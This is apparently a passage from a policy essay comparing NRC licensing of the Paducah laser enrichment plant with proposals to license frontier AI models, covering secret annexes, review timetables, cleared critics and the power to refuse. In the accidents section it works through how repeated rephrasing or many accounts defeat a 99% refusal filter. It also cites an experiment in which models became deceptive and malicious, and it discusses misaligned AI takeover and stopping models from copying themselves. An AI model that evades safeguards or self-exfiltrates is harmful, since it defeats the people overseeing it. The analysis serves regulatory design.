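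Approved rooms would suit an AI developer's test questions, the versions of its model without safeguards and the reviewers' reports, but they can't protect the weights of a model that customers are using. An enrichment company can run its plant while the rotor drawings stay in a safe, but an AI company needs the weights for every answer its model gives, so it keeps copies in the data centres that serve its customers. Those weights would need something closer to the NRC's approval of classified computers, in which a named official formally accepts the risk of running the system. Neither measure would protect weights that the developer publishes.

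Cleared reviewers inside the licensing agency would also make that agency responsible for the safety judgment. At the NRC, the people who read the secret evidence also write the safety findings, so the agency can't claim that somebody else judged the design. The June 2026 executive order on frontier AI separates these jobs. The NSA sets the classified benchmark, and nobody issues a public finding. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "a significant institutional choice" to give an intelligence agency the lead role in evaluating commercial AI.

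The difficulty is finding enough reviewers. In the NRC's *Acceptance of Global Laser Enrichment, LLC Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility License Application* (2025), the staff estimated 8,500 hours for the safety review and 1,800 for the environmental review. The total cost, including $800,000 for contractors, was about $4.1 million. The estimated effort was about 40% below the average for earlier enrichment reviews. To fit 8,500 hours into the 30 days that the June order allows for early government access, an agency would need about 50 people working full-time.

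Staffing would be a bigger obstacle than money. The annual budget of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre would pay for only two reviews on this scale, but an AI agency could charge applicants for its work, as the NRC does. The people who understand frontier models well enough to review them mostly work for the developers, and many are foreign nationals who can't get a clearance, so an AI agency would do better to keep the classified part of its work small.

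### A guide agreed before the tests

Before any test, the agency and the developer could agree on a list of which kinds of results to publish and which to protect, similar to a classification guide. For example, they might publish the share of harmful requests that a model refused and protect the wording of those it did not.

Without such a list, a developer or an official can call an embarrassing result too dangerous to publish, and outsiders can't tell whether that is true. Agreeing on the list before anyone knows the results removes most of the temptation to do this. It would also avoid some legal trouble, since officials generally can't classify a company's private findings, but the company can agree to handle them in a certain way.

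AI guides would go out of date quickly. The current version of the main guide for Paducah dates from November 2016, according to the NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment, LLC; (Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility)* (2026). A guide to language models from that time would predate the transformer, the design today's models use. An AI guide would need revision every few months and would still miss some results that nobody had foreseen.

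The NRC requires doubtful items to be protected until a classifier decides. This does little harm when doubtful items are rare. In AI, the doubtful results would often be the newest and most important ones, so the same rule could hide what the public needs to know. It might help to let protection lapse after a deadline, such as 60 days, unless an official gave written reasons to extend it. The classification guide should be public, unlike the Paducah one, which only people with a Q clearance can read.

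### Layers, and the secret annex

Many AI developers already release a "system card" with a new model. It describes the model's tests and safeguards, somewhat like the public version of a license application. But the developer decides what to leave out, and no regulator compares the public version with the full one. Under the NRC's practice, the developer would file everything with the regulator, mark what it wants to withhold and justify the commercial redactions in a sworn statement.

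The secret parts of an enrichment plant are mostly separate from the dangerous parts, but in AI they are often the same. If testers find that a model can get a novice past the hardest step in growing a virus, the public has a very strong reason to know about it, but the details are also what an attacker would most want.

As a partial remedy, reviewers could report how many novices succeeded with the model and how many succeeded without it, but withhold the step at which it helped. This would give the public more information than the NRC's reports on enrichment plants usually do, since those seldom show how close a result came to the limit.

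A public report that rests on a secret annex also needs a public standard. When NRC staff call an accident at Piketon "highly unlikely", a reader can look up the definition, which is less than once in 100,000 years. Nobody has set an equivalent figure for AI, and developers choose their own thresholds. Readers would learn very little from a statement that a secret annex supports a finding of acceptable risk until the reviewing agency published how much risk it accepts.

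The annex should also be short, because secrets leak. Hatz cites Toby Ord's study of the wartime bomb project, whose security Soviet spies defeated. Ord concluded that even with protection like that at Los Alamos, key ideas would reach rivals about as fast as they did then. Hatz also cites a study by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, which found that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's own deliberation. These findings suggest that an agency should thoroughly protect a few dangerous details instead of loosely protecting whole reports.

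### Opponents and foreign owners

The AI counterpart of giving an intervenor a security clearance would be to let an outside critic read the protected evidence and argue to an independent judge against release. Developers want approval, and an agency's staff usually favor it by the end of a long review, so someone else should have the job of looking for faults.

The NRC's rules on standing would not work for AI. At Paducah the Board turned away a man who lived 17 miles from the site, but an AI model has no site from which to measure distance. Depending on how the rules were read, either everyone or nobody would have standing. Congress would have to name the people who may object, such as state attorneys general or a public advocate with a technical staff.

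The NRC's timetable would not work for AI either. The Paducah order gave people 60 days to file objections but allowed the NRC 190 days to finish the background checks and paperwork for Safeguards Information. People could file late objections based on that information. An AI agency could avoid the wait by vetting a panel of critics in advance and choosing from it for each case. The critics would need protection from being dismissed for objecting often.

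Giving opponents security clearances is the least tested part of the arrangement, but an AI agency could easily copy one of its rules. Judges who rely on secret evidence must take into account that the other side had no chance to rebut it. The agency could do the same in its written findings without taking extra time.

An AI agency could apply the NRC's foreign ownership test to a developer's shareholders, lenders and cloud providers. The NRC's measured response to foreign ownership is also worth copying. It licensed GLE despite its foreign owners, because a company can bar its owners from classified matters. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, by contrast, covered every foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

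But a foreign government could probably gain access to an AI company more easily by recruiting or pressuring an employee than through ownership, and a clearance requirement strict enough to prevent that would exclude many of the best researchers. An ownership test would also reach only companies that apply for a licence, and a foreign developer can publish its weights without one.

### Sixteen months against a few weeks

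Orano expects to run its plant for 40 years under one licence, and Centrus is still working with the centrifuge that the NRC licensed in 2007. But AI developers now release leading models within weeks of each other. If a model had entered review on 4 August 2025, the day the NRC accepted GLE's application, a decision at the same pace would have come on 30 November 2026, at least seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos, whose hacking ability changed Washington's view of the risks.

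The June order, by contrast, sets only a 30-day window for government access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The NRC took 38 days just to decide that GLE's application was complete enough to review.

The NRC can review a familiar design faster. For Project IKE, the staff will use the similarities with Eagle Rock to save time but still "perform a complete regulatory review", according to World Nuclear News. For a 2026 request from the operator at Piketon, the NRC scheduled 14 weeks between its questions and its decision.

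An AI agency could limit part of its review of a new model to what has changed since the last one, but not all of it. A developer's arrangements for guarding weights, watching for misuse and reporting incidents change slowly, but the model's behaviour may change quickly. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code, and some of the models then became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. A regulator who saw only that the developer had added some programming examples would have missed this.

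It makes sense to license the developer for several years and test each model separately. Reviewers would do the slow parts of an NRC review, such as checking security plans and foreign ownership, only once. They would repeat the behavioural tests for every model, and many of those can run automatically.

AI review could also borrow the sequence in Section 193 of the Atomic Energy Act, under which the NRC decides before construction and inspects before start-up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes something similar in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a safety case before starting one, and eventually perhaps need approval. Refusing approval before training costs the company much less than refusing it for a finished model. But a model can't be tested before it is trained, and small-scale tests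 are a poorer guide for AI than for enrichment. USEC ran a small test cascade before it built anything large, and GLE has its test loop, whereas new abilities can appear in AI models as they are scaled up. Approval before training would therefore have to focus on security and on what the company promises to test later.

### Accidents and attackers

The laser process at Paducah is new, but the main hazard is still uranium hexafluoride, which is as poisonous there as in any other plant. This is probably one reason the staff could review the plant in 16 months. A new AI model, by contrast, can introduce a new hazard.

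The clearest difference appears in the NRC's index method for scoring accidents. A device that must act, such as an automatic cut-off, scores −2, which means that it fails about once in 100 times. A filter that blocks 99 of every 100 harmful requests to a model looks like the same kind of safeguard. But a cylinder doesn't try to burst, and a person who wants instructions for growing a virus can rephrase the question. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is

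1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If a developer closes an account after five suspicious requests, the chance of getting past the filter falls to about 5% per account, but someone with 60 accounts is back at 95%. The risk depends heavily on how hard it is to open new accounts, which testing the filter alone doesn't measure.

The NRC leaves deliberate harm out of its accident analysis and covers it in security plans, which reviewers check against a standard without estimating probabilities. For power reactors, the NRC also defines a reference attacker, called the design basis threat, whom the plant's defences must be able to stop. That approach suits AI misuse better than the accident scores do. An agency could specify an attacker with a certain level of skill, a month to work and 100 accounts, and require the developer to show that such an attacker would fail.

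Neither method covers a model that pursues its own aims. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear energy as the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, and compares a reactor meltdown with a takeover by misaligned AI. It concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI disaster can seem unclear compared with those of a nuclear one. It also warns against rules that reward superficial compliance. An agency that copied the NRC's tables of probabilities would risk doing so, since developers would fill the tables with guesses.

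*Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) suggests that it will be hard to use traditional safety cases to give nuclear regulators the certainty they require about AI systems inside nuclear facilities.

### What the power to refuse does

The NRC has never refused an enrichment licence in a final decision, but the possibility of refusal affects the whole review. USEC revised its Piketon application 18 times. When the staff let GLE file its security plans late, they warned that they might deny the application if GLE missed the deadline. A reviewer who can only advise an AI developer has to rely on the developer to take the advice seriously.

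In practice the US government has begun to hold models back anyway. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Twelve days later, on 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. That was fast, but nobody published the criteria the model had to meet or the reasons for clearing it. The power to refuse is the part of the NRC's system that a government can most easily acquire informally, but acquiring it that way doesn't provide an application, staff findings or a right to object.

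### One application, sorted into layers

Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a new model without publishing the weights, under a law that copies the NRC's system. The developer applies for a license on 1 January 2027. One of its main claims is that the model, with its safeguards on, gives a novice no significant help in growing a dangerous virus. The developer tested this in a laboratory trial in which some novices used the model and others had only the internet.

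| Layer | What the developer files in it | Who can read it | When a critic gets it, at Paducah's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | The claim, the limit the model has to meet, and how many novices succeeded in each group | Anyone | Soon after filing |
| Sensitive unclassified information | The full design of the trial and the training methods | Reviewers, and critics who sign a nondisclosure agreement | About 40 days after the hearing notice, plus a judge's order |
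| AI counterpart of Safeguards Information | The steps where the model helped, the prompts that got past its safeguards, and how the company guards the weights | Reviewers and critics who pass a background check | About 190 days after the notice, plus a judge's order |
| Classified | The government's own tests, and anything on nuclear weapons design | People with a clearance and a need to know | No fixed time |

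The third layer holds the most important evidence. Congress would have to create this AI version of Safeguards Information. This would be a smaller step than classifying AI research, because the law could bind people who receive the material in confidence without stopping the company's scientists from publishing. Reviewers would need a background check instead of a Q clearance, so an agency could probably hire from a larger pool.

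The next table applies the Paducah timetable to the model. The dates in the middle come from the schedule the staff set in August 2025. The staff finished two months early, so some of these steps may have taken less time than scheduled.

| Step | At Paducah | For the model |
|---|---|---|
| Staff accept the application | 38 days after filing | 8 February 2027 |
| Staff draft their questions and a first version of their report | Within 5 months of acceptance | By early July 2027 |
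| Agency publishes the hearing notice | 7 months | About 10 September 2027 |
| Company finishes answering, and staff trace selected hazards from start to finish | Within 9 months | By early November 2027 |
| Staff complete the draft of their final report | Within 14 months | By early April 2028 |
| Agency decides | 16 months | Early June 2028 |

A critic who asked for the third layer right after the notice might have to wait until mid-March 2028 for the background check and paperwork. The critic would then have about four weeks from the judge's order to file an objection. Even if the judge ruled at once, that would leave about seven weeks before the decision. If the objection led to a contested hearing, the original Paducah order would have given the judges up to 245 days from the staff's final reports, which could take the case into early 2029, long after the developer would have wanted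 to replace the model.

If the developer were already licensed and the critics already vetted, most of these steps would be finished before the model arrived. Reviewers could spend their time on the trial, the prompts that got through and the classified tests. Thirty days might then be enough to check a model's hacking ability, since those tests run on computers. It probably wouldn't be enough to repeat the virus trial, because novices need weeks to learn laboratory work and cell growth can't be rushed. The agency could let the developer start the trial early on an unfinished version, though the result might not hold for the final one.

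### The argument over nuclear-style licensing

Mark and Scher make one of the fullest recent cases for licensing. They argue that governments have usually regulated a technology after a disaster, which could be too late for an AI system more capable than people. They want developers to have to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Their three examples are the NRC and the agencies that certify aircraft and approve medicines. From the NRC they take the requirement to build in features that prevent accidents, which in AI could mean keeping some systems off the internet and stopping models from copying themselves to outside computers. A year earlier, Salvador had also argued for approval before release, in *Certified Safe* (2024).

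The best-known objection is that AI is too unlike nuclear technology. Hatz lists the usual reasons: AI is software, it has uses across the whole economy, private companies lead its development, it changes fast, and experts disagree about the danger. She answers that a comparison can be useful without a close match, for instance by showing which policies would fail. That is a good reason to make the comparison, but it doesn't show that licensing would work.

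Because AI models are becoming more efficient, a licensing rule that applies only to the largest ones would soon miss smaller ones with the same abilities. *Certified Safe* notes that Mistral-7B, a small model from late 2023, outperformed the best model of 2021, which was 40 times its size. Enrichment has no comparable problem, since a plant's output still depends on how much separative work its machines can do. Licensing the largest models could still give defenders time to prepare, because dangerous abilities would appear in those models before spreading to smaller ones.

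US law sets further conditions. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the authority, so Congress would have to grant it explicitly. They expect courts to find that the First Amendment protects a model's algorithms and perhaps its output as speech, but not its weights. Where a licence restricts speech, the rules generally need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government must justify a refusal. This last requirement would reverse the NRC's practice of making the company show that its plant is safe. Courts don't require these safeguards for rules that apply regardless of what the speech is about, but a test for virus recipes may not count as such a rule.

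Writing the rules would also take a long time. According to Mark and Scher, the White House budget office can hold a major rule for up to 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60 days, and the budget office can then hold the rule for up to another 90 days. In total, this can take about eight months, not counting drafting. They suggest that Congress exempt the agency from some of these steps.

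The NRC's practice offers another way to avoid the delay. Its safety rule requires serious accidents to be "highly unlikely" but leaves the numbers to the company's application and the staff's review plan. The agency can revise that plan more easily than a regulation. An AI rule could likewise state the goal and leave the tests to guidance, but vague rules are easier to challenge in court, particularly if a judge sees the licence as a limit on speech.

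The fear that a licensing power would serve politics has grown since June. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the export controls on Anthropic and the staged launch of GPT-5.6 already amount to licensing, although the executive order explicitly disclaims it. The centre warns that under secret rules a president could give one party's campaign early access to a model and deny it to the other, or hold back a rival of a company in which his family had invested. It still wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

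Even the NRC's shortened procedure would improve on the present arrangement for AI. GLE knew which rules it had to meet, the public could read most of its application, and the staff had to explain their findings in writing.

Another obstacle in Congress is the effect a federal law would have on state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the draft Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many of those laws. The Atomic Energy Act also keeps enrichment plants under federal control, but it gave a federal agency the power to refuse a licence.

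The NRC is also less independent than it used to be. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* describes how executive orders in 2025 let the White House budget office oversee the agency's rules and then required shorter licensing deadlines. The institute wants federal policymakers to restore the agency's independence. An AI agency would probably face more pressure, because AI companies are richer and a few weeks' delay can matter to them commercially. Its founding law would have to protect it better than current law protects the NRC.
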